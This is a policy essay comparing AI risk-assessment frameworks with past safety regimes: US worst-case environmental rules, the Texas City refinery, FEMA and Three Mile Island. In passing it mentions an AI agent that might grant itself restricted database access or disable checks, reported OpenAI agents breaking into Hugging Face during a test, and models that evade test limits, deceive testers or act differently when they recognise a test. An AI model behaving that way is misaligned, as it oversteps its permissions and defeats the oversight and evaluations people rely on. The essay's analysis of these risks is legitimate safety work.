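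Politics has also affected the American framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The four functions would stay the same and companies could still test for bias, but they would lose some of the prompts to consider such harms. One prompt, for example, is to prioritise diversity and inclusion in the workforce that manages AI risks. The White House wanted the references removed because it objected to the subjects themselves, not to make room for loss-of-control risks.

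ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, works in a similar way but allows certification. An organisation sets its own AI policy, assesses its risks, chooses measures against them and compares these with a reference list in the standard. It must explain any listed measures it leaves out. An independent auditor can certify that the organisation has such a system and follows it. In July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006 set requirements for the certifying bodies, which should make audits more consistent.

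However, more consistent audits won't make companies' priorities more alike. A recruitment firm that has never tested for loss of control and a developer of advanced agents that has never tested for bias could both hold the certificate. That may be reasonable, since their products differ, but it means a government can't rely on the certificate to ensure that any company covers a particular risk. For that, the government needs a required list of risks, and it will have to deal with arguments over what belongs on it.

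### Company frameworks

The largest AI companies also write their own lists of risks, in "frontier safety" frameworks that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and specify the safeguards a model needs once it reaches them. These frameworks focus on catastrophic risks, while other company policies usually cover ordinary discrimination. Persuasion could fit in either category, because it ranges from dishonest sales pitches to interference in a national election. In 2025, one leading company added it to its framework and another removed it.

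OpenAI's Preparedness Framework originally tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomy. In 2024 the company rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion; a high rating after safeguards would have prevented its release. In April 2025 OpenAI took persuasion out of the framework. It planned to handle the risk through its rules for how models behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a harmful manipulation threshold to its Frontier Safety Framework, covering models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

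Moving a risk from a capability threshold to a usage policy changes when the company acts. Under a threshold, staff test the model before release, and a bad result can delay the release. Under a usage policy, the company mostly looks for customers who break the rules after release. That may work well against a political consultant who runs thousands of fake accounts, but it is less suited to a chatbot that gradually persuades a lonely user to stop taking medication, because no customer has broken a rule. OpenAI's rules for model behaviour could cover this case, but they don't make release depend on a persuasion score.

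The EU Code limits the effect of such a move. OpenAI and Google both signed it, and harmful manipulation is one of the four risks it specifies, so OpenAI still has to assess manipulation for models it releases in Europe, whatever its own framework tracks. No similar requirement exists for discrimination. A signatory can leave it out of its framework and, with a documented argument, out of its assessment under the Code too.

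## Impact assessments: adding worst cases to everyday effects

An impact assessment usually covers a single project, such as a dam or a system that decides who gets a benefit, whereas a company that follows the EU's Code of Practice assesses a model that people may use in thousands of ways. In the usual case, those responsible describe the project, list its effects, judge how likely and severe each is, and record alternatives and safeguards before deciding whether to go ahead. Improbable disasters are hard to assess this way because assessors know little about them and can always imagine a worse one.

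US environmental law is a useful test because, for several years, a rule explicitly required federal agencies to add worst cases to their assessments of everyday effects.

### The worst-case rule

Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, federal agencies report the likely effects of major actions in environmental impact statements. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees the Act, issued regulations on what agencies had to do when they didn't know what the effects would be.

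The Council on Environmental Quality (1986) later reprinted the rule, which first required an agency to admit that information was missing. If the information was essential to the choice and the cost of getting it wasn't exorbitant, the agency had to get it. If the cost was exorbitant, or nobody knew how to find out, the agency had to weigh the need for the project against the possible harm. If it then went ahead, it had to include a "worst case analysis" and indicate how probable the worst case was.

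The rule applied whenever information was missing, whatever the size of the possible harm, so courts used it for very different dangers. *Don't Gut Worst Case Analysis* (Yost, 1983) describes a case about a proposed oil port in Galveston Bay, Texas. The government argued that the loss of a supertanker's entire cargo was too remote to discuss. The court ordered the analysis anyway, because an agency could state how unlikely the loss was. In 1984 another court told the Bureau of Land Management to assume that the herbicides it sprayed on forests could cause cancer, a danger closer to an everyday harm with uncertain effects.

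### The objections and the 1986 replacement

In 1983 the Council proposed requiring agencies to do a worst-case analysis only for effects above some threshold of probability. Yost, who had led the drafting of the original rule, replied that this would defeat the rule's purpose. If a nuclear plant had a 60% chance of melting down within ten years, nobody would build it, so the analysis is most useful for improbable disasters. The Council withdrew the proposal, but in 1985 it moved to replace the rule.

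The Council on Environmental Quality (1985) gave several reasons. An agency could always make its worst case worse by adding another variable. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies risk perception, wrote that "no one knows how to do a worst case analysis". The herbicide ruling had forced an agency to discuss a harm for which it saw no credible evidence. The Council also claimed that agencies were spending substantial time and resources on analyses that decision-makers didn't find useful, which diverted the process from its purpose. In other words, it claimed that worst-case analysis crowded out more useful work, but it gave no figures.

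Under the 1986 replacement, agencies still had to disclose that information was missing and get it if they could afford to. Otherwise they had to explain why it mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence, and evaluate the "reasonably foreseeable" effects by methods that scientists generally accept. Those effects expressly included unlikely catastrophes. Analysis of these catastrophes had to rest on credible scientific evidence rather than pure conjecture, and stay within the "rule of reason", the judges' term for a common-sense limit on what a statement must cover.

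The new rule therefore still covered improbable catastrophes but no longer required agencies to imagine the worst case. A supertanker spill would presumably still qualify, while cancer from a herbicide might not. Agencies also had to include responsible minority views, so they couldn't leave out a danger just because most experts discounted it. They no longer had to state probabilities, although the Council encouraged them to when the figures were reliable. As a result, a reader might learn that a disaster was possible but not how likely it was.

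One commenter asked the Council to make agencies address likely but minor or chronic harms as well as catastrophes. The Council answered that the ordinary part of every statement already covered the minor and chronic harms. The catastrophe clause therefore added to agencies' formal duties without removing any.

### The ski resort and the oil spill

The U.S. Supreme Court considered the worst-case rule in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). The Forest Service wanted to permit a ski resort in Washington State. Its impact statement had almost 150 pages and 12 appendices, and covered subjects from wood smoke to the resort's effects on 75 species. The Service thought development might reduce the local deer herd by 15%, but the state's game department thought the loss could exceed half of a population of more than 30,000. An appeals court ruled that if the Service couldn't get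 adequate information, it had to analyse the worst case.

The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that the Act itself had never required worst-case analysis, so the Council was free to replace its own rule. It added that the Act prohibits uninformed decisions but not unwise ones, which meant the Service could have approved the resort even if it expected to lose every deer, as long as it had examined the loss properly.

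The Court accepted that the old rule had distorted decisions by "overemphasizing highly speculative harms". It relied on the Council's own explanation from 1985, so the ruling isn't independent evidence of crowding out. The case was also a poor example of a highly speculative harm, since nobody doubted that development would harm the deer, and the dispute was about how many.

Less than six weeks before the ruling, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled more than ten million gallons of oil in Alaska, after about nine thousand safe tanker passages through the same waters. A law journal note, *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council and the New "Worst Case Analysis" Regulation* (1989), treats the spill as proof that planners need to consider worst cases. It also argues that federal agencies and developers got rid of the rule because it exposed the weaknesses of their projects and helped opponents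 win in court.

The evidence for that motive is circumstantial. Businesses sent 81 of the 184 comments on the 1985 proposal and federal agencies sent 15, together a bare majority. Most commenters favoured changing the rule. This fits the note's theory, but businesses and agencies would also have complained if the rule really did waste their time.

### Whether worst cases displaced ordinary effects

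Yost argued in 1983 that the burden was small. In 1981, agencies filed 1,033 impact statements, including drafts and supplements, on fewer than 500 projects, and opponents brought 114 lawsuits under the Act. In the four years since the rule took effect, courts had published fewer than five decisions on worst-case analysis.

Yost was defending his own rule, and the number of court decisions is a poor measure of staff time because an agency might write a long worst-case analysis to avoid a lawsuit. His count also ends before the herbicide ruling of 1984. But the Council had access to the agencies that did the work and still did not estimate how many hours they lost.

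The impact statements could provide better evidence. After the Council changed the rule in 1986, the federal appeals court for the western states kept requiring worst-case analysis until the Supreme Court overruled it in 1989. Researchers could compare how many pages agencies in the West and elsewhere gave to ordinary effects, such as noise and air pollution, before, during and after those three years. If that coverage recovered in 1986 elsewhere but only in 1989 in the West, worst cases had probably been crowding it out. Western projects more often involve forests and dams, so researchers would need to compare changes over time rather than simple averages. Hundreds of projects a year would still be a far better sample than a handful of AI institutes.

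Agencies can also neglect catastrophes that no rule requires them to consider. According to Yost, US nuclear regulators long treated the most severe class of reactor accident as too improbable to assess. They did not require it to be considered until after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 and the Council's new regulations.

### The rules since 2025

The 1986 rule no longer applies. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the Council on Environmental Quality to propose rescinding its regulations under the Act (*CEQ NEPA Rulemaking*). The Council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025) took effect that April, and a final rule from the Council (2026) confirmed the removal the following January. The law firm Pillsbury explains that the Council now believes it lacks the authority to bind other agencies, whose own procedures have become the main framework.

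The Act is still in force, so agencies must write impact statements. But the Council no longer sets a common rule on improbable catastrophes, and a dam and a chemical plant may now face different requirements. The Council removed all its regulations under the Act at once, so the removal is no evidence either way on whether the catastrophe clause had taken effort away from assessing everyday effects.

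### What the AI assessments ask

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use software to make or support administrative decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards. The two largest groups of risk questions cover data and effects on people. Their topics include effects on equality, privacy, health and income, and measures against bias. Together they have 36 questions and carry 107 of the 169 available points, or 63%.

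None of the six groups of questions is about loss of control. The closest two, on the system and the algorithm, cover the software's capabilities and whether it will keep learning in use. Even if every question in both counted as loss of control, they would make up 18 of the 65 questions and 19% of the points. The true share is much lower, because these groups also cover who built the system and whether it can explain its results.

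The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment, in Article 27 of the AI Act, applies mainly to public bodies and to companies that assess credit or price life and health insurance. Before they first use a high-risk system, they must describe:

- how they will use it
- how long and how often they will use it
- which groups of people it may affect
- what harm those people may suffer
- how humans will oversee it
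- what they will do if the harm occurs

Only the item on oversight comes close to addressing loss of control. A benefits office could satisfy it by describing how an officer reviews refusals, without asking whether anyone could stop the system if it began to act on its own. The EU has also postponed the duty, along with other high-risk rules, until at least December 2027.

The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) is voluntary guidance for governments and companies on risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Users analyse the system's context, consult the people it may affect, assess the risks and plan safeguards. They judge severity by how serious the harm is, how many people it affects, how long it lasts and whether it can be reversed, and they judge probability separately. The guidance's lists of questions are illustrative and open-ended, so counting the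 questions would mean little. The first six cover the system's sector, function, legal setting, geographical reach, number of people affected and duration of effects. These questions suit a benefits system well, but a severe loss of control would also stand out for its reach, its duration and the number of people affected.

However, HUDERIA lets users end the assessment after the first stage if the effects they have identified are insignificant or unlikely, so an unlikely catastrophe might not reach the later stages. The 1986 American rule kept unlikely effects in the assessment if they would be catastrophic and had scientific support. A similar exception would fix this in HUDERIA without making users speculate about every small project.

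Under the 1978 American rule, an agency that lacked important information it couldn't reasonably obtain had to analyse the worst case. Canada's tool does the opposite, requiring a department that doesn't know the answer to a question to select the option with the lowest score. This makes the form easier to finish, but it favours departments that haven't investigated, and they are likely to know least about loss of control.

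### Scoring a benefits system

Suppose a Canadian department wants software to decide who is eligible for a disability benefit. The first two columns of figures below come from the tool. The last two are invented scores for ordinary software and for an AI agent that can also search other databases, write to applicants and change payment records without an officer's approval. The agent gets the maximum for both the system and the algorithm, and its other scores are the same as the ordinary software's.

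| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Ordinary software | Autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 11 | 11 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 7 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 8 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 30 | 30 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 34 | 34 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 96 | 113 |
| Share of maximum | | | 56.8% | 66.9% |

The tool has four levels, with boundaries at about 25%, 50% and 75%. The ordinary software is at Level III, "high impact". Higher levels have stricter requirements, including for peer review and human involvement in decisions. Level I requirements are light. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that manages Employment Insurance work, for example, list no peer review or public notice.

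A department that earns at least 80% of the 77 points for safeguards gets 15% off its risk score. With 61 points (79.2%), the benefits software keeps its risk score of 96, which is 56.8% of the maximum. One more point (80.5%) lowers the score to 81.6, or 48.3% of the maximum, and moves the software down to Level II. The software also drops to Level II if the department doesn't know the answers to five questions worth three points each, because it scores nothing on them and the risk score falls to 81.

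Without the discount, the agent is also at Level III, despite its maximum scores for the system and the algorithm. The department might give it more points for impact, since an agent that can change payment records could do more damage. But the tool adds points across many subjects, so an extreme danger in one area has a limited effect on the total. A project with the maximum score for impact and no other points would score 30.8%, which is Level II, "moderate impact".

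Officials also learn little from the score about how the agent might go wrong. An agent that has to clear a backlog might give itself access to a restricted database or switch off a check that slows it down. The tool describes safeguards based on consultation, good data, fair procedures and privacy. Some would help, since an audit trail would let officials reconstruct what the agent did. But the descriptions don't mention testing whether an agent stays within its permissions or whether staff can shut it down. The ability to override a decision isn't enough, because an officer could reverse a wrongful refusal without discovering what else the agent had changed.

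### Adding loss of control to the score

The Secretariat could add questions about autonomy. It has expanded the tool before, from a version with 51 risk questions and 34 on safeguards. But if it just added the new questions to the total, ordinary software would look safer. If they carried 25 points and the benefits software scored zero on all of them, its total would stay at 96 while the maximum rose to 194. Its share would fall from 56.8% to 49.5%, moving it from Level III to Level II. The department would face lighter requirements for the same risk of wrongly refusing disabled people their benefits.

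The scoring itself would then crowd out discrimination, even if nobody spent less time on it. The Secretariat could prevent this by moving the boundaries between levels. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that Canada has adjusted the scoring before as it added questions. A more reliable solution would be to score loss of control separately and apply the requirements of whichever score gives the higher level. Ordinary software would then stay at Level III, and good data and a fair appeals process couldn't offset a dangerous agent's autonomy.

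### Assessing a deployment or a model

An assessment of one deployment works well when the department can identify the people at risk. A benefits office knows who its claimants are, so it can ask disabled people about the form, compare refusal rates between groups and give everyone a way to appeal. The harm also depends heavily on the setting, because a model that is harmless when it translates letters may be dangerous when it decides claims.

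The same office is poorly placed to assess whether a model deceives its testers, because the developer controls the training and can run tests that the office can't. If ten departments use the same model, each may repeat the same weak test or assume another has done a better one. Departments are supposed to complete Canada's assessment tool at the start of a project's design and again before the system goes into use. If a department buys an existing model, both assessments come after the training that shaped the model's behaviour.

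Some harm may occur before any deployment. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test, so no benefits office or other customer would have filled in an impact assessment for them. Nobody would have thought to consult Hugging Face, an outside company.

American environmental law has a precedent for assessing a technology before anyone chooses a site for it. In 1973 a federal appeals court required the Atomic Energy Commission to write an impact statement for its whole breeder reactor programme before individual commercial plants were planned. The court acknowledged that an agency "need not foresee the unforeseeable", but held that having to make some forecasts did not excuse the agency from writing a statement. An early assessment can still influence which technology gets built, but by the time a plant needs a permit, the government may already have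 spent the money that could have funded an alternative.

For AI, the equivalent is an assessment by the developer before it trains a model or uses it internally. The EU Code calls for some of this work, for the risks it requires developers to assess. HUDERIA also covers design and development, but its opening questions are written for systems with a sector and an intended purpose, and a general-purpose model may have neither. A developer's assessment should also cover discrimination, because training can produce biases that a benefits office can detect but can't remove.

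The two assessments are most useful if the developer and the department share their results with each other. A department can refuse to let an agent change payment records if it learns from the developer that the agent sometimes bypasses checks. If the department then finds that the agent rejects more claims from people who write in a minority dialect, the developer can look for the cause in the model, which other departments may also use.

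## Older safety bodies with everyday and catastrophic duties

AI institutes and AI impact assessments are too new to show what happens when an organisation divides its effort between common and rare dangers for decades. Refineries, emergency agencies and nuclear regulators have done this, and official inquiries examined their budgets, training and internal memos after disasters. At BP's Texas City refinery, good figures on everyday injuries made the danger of an explosion hard to see. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency became part of a department that put terrorism ahead of hurricanes. Before the accident at Three Mile Island, nuclear regulators concentrated on large pipe ruptures and paid too little attention to small failures.

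### Injury rates at Texas City

The oil industry calls preventing slips, falls and vehicle accidents "personal safety", and preventing major leaks, fires and explosions "process safety". Refinery managers are responsible for both. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at a refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180, according to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) by the Chemical Safety Board (CSB), the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents.

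At the CSB's urging, BP set up and funded an independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. Its eleven members included Nancy Leveson, who developed the safety-engineering methods that the STAMP/STPA paper applies to loss of control. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, examined all five of BP's US refineries. It found that BP had emphasised personal safety and greatly reduced injuries, but had then mistaken the lower injury rate for evidence that process safety was also acceptable.

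Injury rates are a poor guide to explosion risk because injuries and explosions have different causes. Handrails and seat belts prevent injuries but don't keep a corroded pipe from failing. Explosions are also too rare for managers to judge the risk by counting them. If a refinery's yearly chance of a major explosion doubles from 1% to 2%, it still has an 82% chance of going ten years without one. Its managers could halve the injury rate in that time and believe the site had become safer.

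The public regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), made a similar mistake. It enforces rules on both everyday injuries and process safety, but it chose sites to inspect largely by their injury rates, even when the danger was catastrophic. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* quotes a CSB investigator who said that OSHA had made only one planned process-safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, although the refinery had fatal accidents between 1985 and 2005. OSHA is a more relevant example than BP because it is a public body with a mixed mandate.

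Cost cutting mattered at least as much as measurement. According to EHS Today's *Anatomy of a Tragedy*, budget cuts had reduced the number of operators and their training, and executives set a "challenge" to cut the budget by another 25% in 2005. Attempts to replace a 1950s blowdown drum, a vessel that receives material released from the refinery's equipment, also failed because of cost. The CSB blamed years of cost cutting by BP and the previous owner, Amoco. So personal safety may not have taken much money from process safety, but the good injury figures made the cuts look harmless.

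### Separate indicators and whether they worked

In the press release *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*, the CSB called on BP to add a process-safety expert to its board, improve incident reporting and measure safety with new indicators. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute, an industry body, published a standard for such indicators. They range from serious leaks to events that triggered a safety device to routine matters such as overdue maintenance.

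Events like these happen often enough to be counted. A refinery whose small leaks rise from 20 to 40 in a year has a warning it can act on, while a doubling in the risk of an explosion would go unnoticed. Separate indicators also keep success in one area from hiding failure in the other, unless managers combine them into a single safety score. Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment has this weakness because it adds together points for very different dangers.

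Evidence that the indicators prevented accidents is thin. CSB's *Investigation Digest* (2025) looks back on the explosion after twenty years. A passage quoted in Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board marks 20th anniversary of Texas City refinery explosion* lists the development and tracking of safety indicators among the "significant advancements" since then, along with more attention to process safety. Companies could have made these changes without explosions becoming any rarer. Rodriguez (2011), in *Impact of BP Baker Report*, surveyed safety staff and decision-makers about the panel's effect on their own organisations and on the industry. Such a survey can reasonably show whether people noticed the report, but insiders who have worked hard on safety may be inclined to say it has improved.

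Serious accidents continued despite these lessons. In 2022 a chemical release and fire killed two workers at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio, one of the five sites that the Baker Panel had reviewed. One accident can't show that the indicators failed, because there might have been more without them. A better test would compare serious leaks at refineries that adopted the indicators early with those at refineries that adopted them late. Researchers would need an independent count, because staff often report more leaks when an indicator is first introduced.

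### The emergency agency and terrorism

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) helps states prepare for and recover from disasters of all kinds. President Carter created it in 1979, partly because of the poor federal response to Three Mile Island, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. In 2003 FEMA became part of the new Department of Homeland Security. A presidential directive that year required the department to prepare for "all hazards" but place special emphasis on terrorism.

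The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the department carried out this instruction. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2005) gives the amounts of the main grants to police, fire services and other emergency workers. The shares in the last column are calculated from its figures.

| Fiscal year | Terrorism grants, $ million | All-hazards grants, $ million | All-hazards share |
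|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 130 | 103 | 44% |
| 2002 | 403 | 538 | 57% |
| 2003 | 2,500 | 918 | 27% |
| 2004 | 2,925 | 1,000 | 25% |
| 2005 | 2,385 | 960 | 29% |
| 2006 (proposed) | 2,640 | 720 | 21% |

Between 2001 and 2005 the all-hazards share fell by about a third, but the amount rose ninefold because both kinds of grant grew amid the alarm after the attacks of September 2001. However, $715 million of the $960 million in all-hazards grants in 2005 went to a programme for fire departments. The main grant for states' general emergency planning was $180 million, about 5% of the total for both kinds of grant.

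Much of the terrorism money could in principle have helped with hurricanes. The department had listed 36 capabilities that emergency workers needed, and GAO judged that 30 of them, including search and rescue, applied to every kind of disaster. The other six applied only to terrorism, and five of these concerned prevention, since intelligence work can't prevent natural disasters. Officials said local services were allowed to buy equipment with more than one use.

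The rules often worked against this. *FY05 Homeland Security Grant Program* (2004), the department's guidance for 2005, required exercises funded by its three main terrorism grants to use terrorism-related scenarios. *A Failure of Initiative*, a House committee's report on Hurricane Katrina, describes how the department refused a request from New Orleans for cheap aluminium boats to rescue people from floods. Alabama took part in about 50 exercises a year, and officials there said the funding rules made almost all of them about terrorism.

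National planning also focused on terrorism. Twelve of the department's 15 planning scenarios were terrorist attacks. NBC News' *Was FEMA ready for a disaster like Katrina?* cites a July 2004 list of 222 planned exercises. Two involved hurricanes, and both also included a terrorist attack. The department's official measure of output, according to a performance assessment published by the White House, was the number of exercises it funded, so it could meet its target without any exercises on floods. In 2005 it met its target of 540 exactly.

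The effect on local staff may have been larger than the budgets show. The director of emergency management in King County, Washington, told the Los Angeles Times, in *A Diminished FEMA Scrambles to the Rescue*, that his staff used to spend 75% of their time preparing for natural hazards, mostly earthquakes. That had fallen to 25%, with the rest spent administering Homeland Security grants. This is only one director's estimate, but budget figures don't measure staff time. A grant can add to the budget and still crowd out other work because of the paperwork it requires.

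### What Katrina showed about the agency

Hurricane Katrina reached Louisiana on 29 August 2005, seven weeks after the GAO published its audit. The storm killed 1,326 people, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *A Performance Review of FEMA's Disaster Management Activities* (2006). The inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, concluded that terrorism had "overshadowed" natural hazards, although the Gulf Coast had experienced 91 declared disasters and emergencies in ten years, all natural.

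The same review also contains the best evidence that attention to terrorism doesn't explain all of FEMA's failures. FEMA stopped running large exercises in 1998, three years before the September 2001 attacks and five years before it joined DHS. The DHS Office of Inspector General found no FEMA planning for catastrophic natural disasters before 2001, apart from hurricane evacuation plans. Such planning began only afterwards, when attention to terrorism was at its height. In July 2004 officials worked through a scenario in which an imaginary storm, Hurricane Pam, flooded New Orleans. But FEMA's leaders never funded a second series of sessions, due in April 2005, on subjects such as transport, communications and security. FEMA had also asked for $4.5 million, less than 0.2% of what the terrorism grants received in 2005, to plan for catastrophes in five high-risk areas, but didn't get it.

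FEMA might have struggled with Katrina under any mandate. *A Failure of Initiative* suggests that the storm's scale overwhelmed a system that could have handled a smaller storm, and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues that FEMA never had the resources for a disaster of that size. In a later review, the GAO advised Congress to consider, before moving FEMA again, whether poor leadership and inadequate resources had caused the failures.

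Congress kept FEMA in the Department of Homeland Security. The Senate's report, *Hurricane Katrina*, had argued that a department of 180,000 people could contribute more in a catastrophe than an independent agency of 2,500. The 2006 reform act made natural disasters, terrorism and other man-made disasters all part of FEMA's primary mission, and the preparedness grants moved to FEMA in April 2007. Congress responded to neglect under a mixed mandate by stating the mandate more firmly and giving FEMA control of the grants.

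The department had already loosened its exercise rules. *FY 2006 Homeland Security Grant Program* (2005) let states use most of the grants for exercises on natural disasters, but only if the scenario was catastrophic, so an ordinary flood still didn't qualify. After the reform, the DHS Office of Inspector General (2008) reported progress in many areas but said that FEMA was generally not fully prepared for a catastrophic disaster.

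### Small failures at Three Mile Island

In Texas City, attention to everyday safety obscured the duty to prevent catastrophes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) came close to making the opposite mistake. It was responsible for preventing reactor accidents of every size, but it built its licensing rules around a few dramatic ones.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), often called the Kemeny Commission, traced the problem to a belief among regulators and companies that if a plant could handle the worst equipment failures, they needn't worry about lesser accidents. They had reasonably asked what the worst possible failure would be. One answer was a break in a huge pipe that carries cooling water to the reactor, so they designed plants to survive it.

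A large break happens so fast that machines have to respond automatically, while a small leak develops slowly and its outcome may depend on the operators. Because the rules concentrated on large breaks, they made operators look unimportant. Licence applicants also only had to analyse single failures, not what would happen if two systems failed independently. Training followed the licensing rules, so operators didn't practise for such combinations either.

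On 28 March 1979, at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, a relief valve opened as it should and then failed to close. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but operators took this to mean it was shut. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The emergency cooling system started automatically, but the operators feared there was too much water and cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. Much of the reactor core was uncovered for long periods and was severely damaged, which the emergency system would have prevented if the operators had left it running.

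In September 1977, the same kind of valve that later failed at Three Mile Island stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also interfered with the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9% of its full power, so little harm resulted. An engineer at the company that supplied both reactors warned that the same error could cause a very serious accident and urged that operators be given clear instructions. No one had issued those instructions when the valve stuck at Three Mile Island thirteen months after the warning.

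Preparing for large breaks didn't prepare the plant for the effects of a small one. The NRC had accepted that after a large break, hydrogen wouldn't build up to significant levels for weeks. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that this much smaller accident produced enough hydrogen in ten hours to cause a burn or explosion inside the containment building. The protective zone used for emergency planning extended only two miles from the plant, although the plant's utility had calculated it from a far more serious accident. During the actual accident, officials considered evacuating people up to 20 miles away.

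Little radiation escaped, and the Kemeny Commission judged that the main health effect was severe but short-lived mental stress. It put the accident's cost at $1 billion to $2 billion and couldn't be certain how much worse the accident might have become.

Ignorance was only part of the problem. In a *Supplemental View by Thomas H. Pigford*, one of the commissioners pointed out that engineers had analysed and predicted accidents of this type. GAO's *Three Mile Island*, a review of eight investigations, found that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but, given its approach to licensing, hadn't thought most of them important. As Yost noted in his defence of worst-case analysis, the NRC also long dismissed the most severe class of accident as too improbable to assess. It focused instead on dramatic accidents that its safety systems could, in theory, control.

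The Kemeny Commission recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator, improving training, and doing more to study small accidents, which are more likely than large ones. The government kept the five commissioners but gave their chairman more power.

### What guided effort in each case

| | Texas City | FEMA | Nuclear regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties | Everyday injuries and major accidents | Natural disasters, accidents and terrorism | Reactor accidents of every size |
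| What guided effort | Injury rates | Terrorism conditions on grants and exercises | Licensing rules based on large breaks and single failures |
| What suffered | Process safety | Preparation for hurricanes and floods | Small leaks and operator training |
| Main response | Separate process-safety indicators | All-hazards mission in law and control of grants | Better training and changes at the top of the NRC |

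People neglected the rare danger at Texas City and the more common one in the other two cases. In all three cases, they worked towards whatever their superiors or regulators checked. This fits the multitask model, in which effort follows rewards, and it makes severity a poor predictor of which duty people will neglect.

FEMA's experience shows that shared methods do not necessarily protect the less favoured duty. Five-sixths of the capabilities on the Department of Homeland Security's list were useful for any disaster, and few AI institutes could match that overlap between their work on discrimination and on loss of control. Preparation for hurricanes still suffered, because the department's grant rules determined which emergencies people practised for and prevented states from making full use of the overlap.

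### A schedule that covered both

FEMA also provides the closest example of success. In the late 1990s it required states that took its grants to follow a four-year cycle of exercises. They practised for a natural disaster, a technological disaster and a national security event in the first three years, and in the fourth chose a scenario that matched their own risks. This schedule kept floods in the programme even after a frightening news story, and terrorism even after a run of quiet years. FEMA dropped the requirement in 2000, when it combined several grants into one and gave the states more freedom.

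Dave Liebersbach, then president of the National Emergency Management Association, told a House subcommittee in April 2005 that the successful response to the previous year's hurricanes had depended on the older programmes. He predicted failure within five years if the department kept neglecting hazards other than terrorism. But Liebersbach represented officials who wanted more money for natural disasters, and he was speaking of all the earlier programmes, not the exercise cycle alone. The 2004 storms were also much less destructive than Katrina. The cycle guaranteed that states practised for each kind of disaster, but not that they practised for one large enough to overwhelm them.

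An AI institute could easily copy the schedule. It might test every major model for discrimination, psychological harm and loss of control, and reserve a fourth test for whatever its staff found most worrying. It would still have to set a minimum standard for each test.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Refinery engineers know how a leak becomes an explosion, and they can check their indicators against decades of accidents. AI evaluators have only a few serious incidents with agents to study, most of them from 2026, and no settled account of which small failures lead to large ones. A model's attempt to get around a test's limits looks like a good candidate for the equivalent of a leak. But inspection doesn't change how a corroded pipe behaves, whereas a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. A fall in the number of such attempts could mean that models have become safer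 or that they have become better at spotting tests. Valves also work much as they did in 1979, while indicators for AI may become outdated with each new generation of models.

The nuclear case also differs because a stuck valve and a melted core are stages of the same accident, so studying small failures directly helped prevent large ones. Discrimination in hiring software doesn't usually grow into loss of control. Ordinary security and configuration errors are a closer parallel to the valve. The UN panel found that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and a badly configured task contributed to some of the incidents at the UK's AI Security Institute. An institute that studied only sophisticated deception could miss such errors for much the same reasons the NRC missed the valve.

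Inquiries after a disaster also tend to find neglect, because investigators know where to look. EHS Today remarks that investigators often conclude that an accident would never have happened if a company had followed basic rules. But if 60 of 100 refineries wrongly relied on injury rates, and this had no effect on explosions, about six in ten inquiries would still find the mistake at the site that exploded. To show that the mistake contributes to explosions, researchers need to know how common it is at refineries that didn't explode. The Baker Panel provided some of this evidence when it found serious deficiencies at all five BP refineries. Only one of the five had exploded, however, which makes it harder to attribute the explosion to those deficiencies alone.

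Documents written before a disaster are more trustworthy on this point. The GAO published its figures on grants before Katrina, and 31 of the 39 local emergency services that answered its question had already said that the department's training, exercises and grants weren't focused on all hazards. The auditors hadn't chosen the services at random. The engineer's warning about emergency cooling also came before Three Mile Island. These records show that the imbalances were real and that people noticed them before the disasters. They can't show how often similar warnings aren't followed by a disaster, because inquiries are held only after disasters happen.
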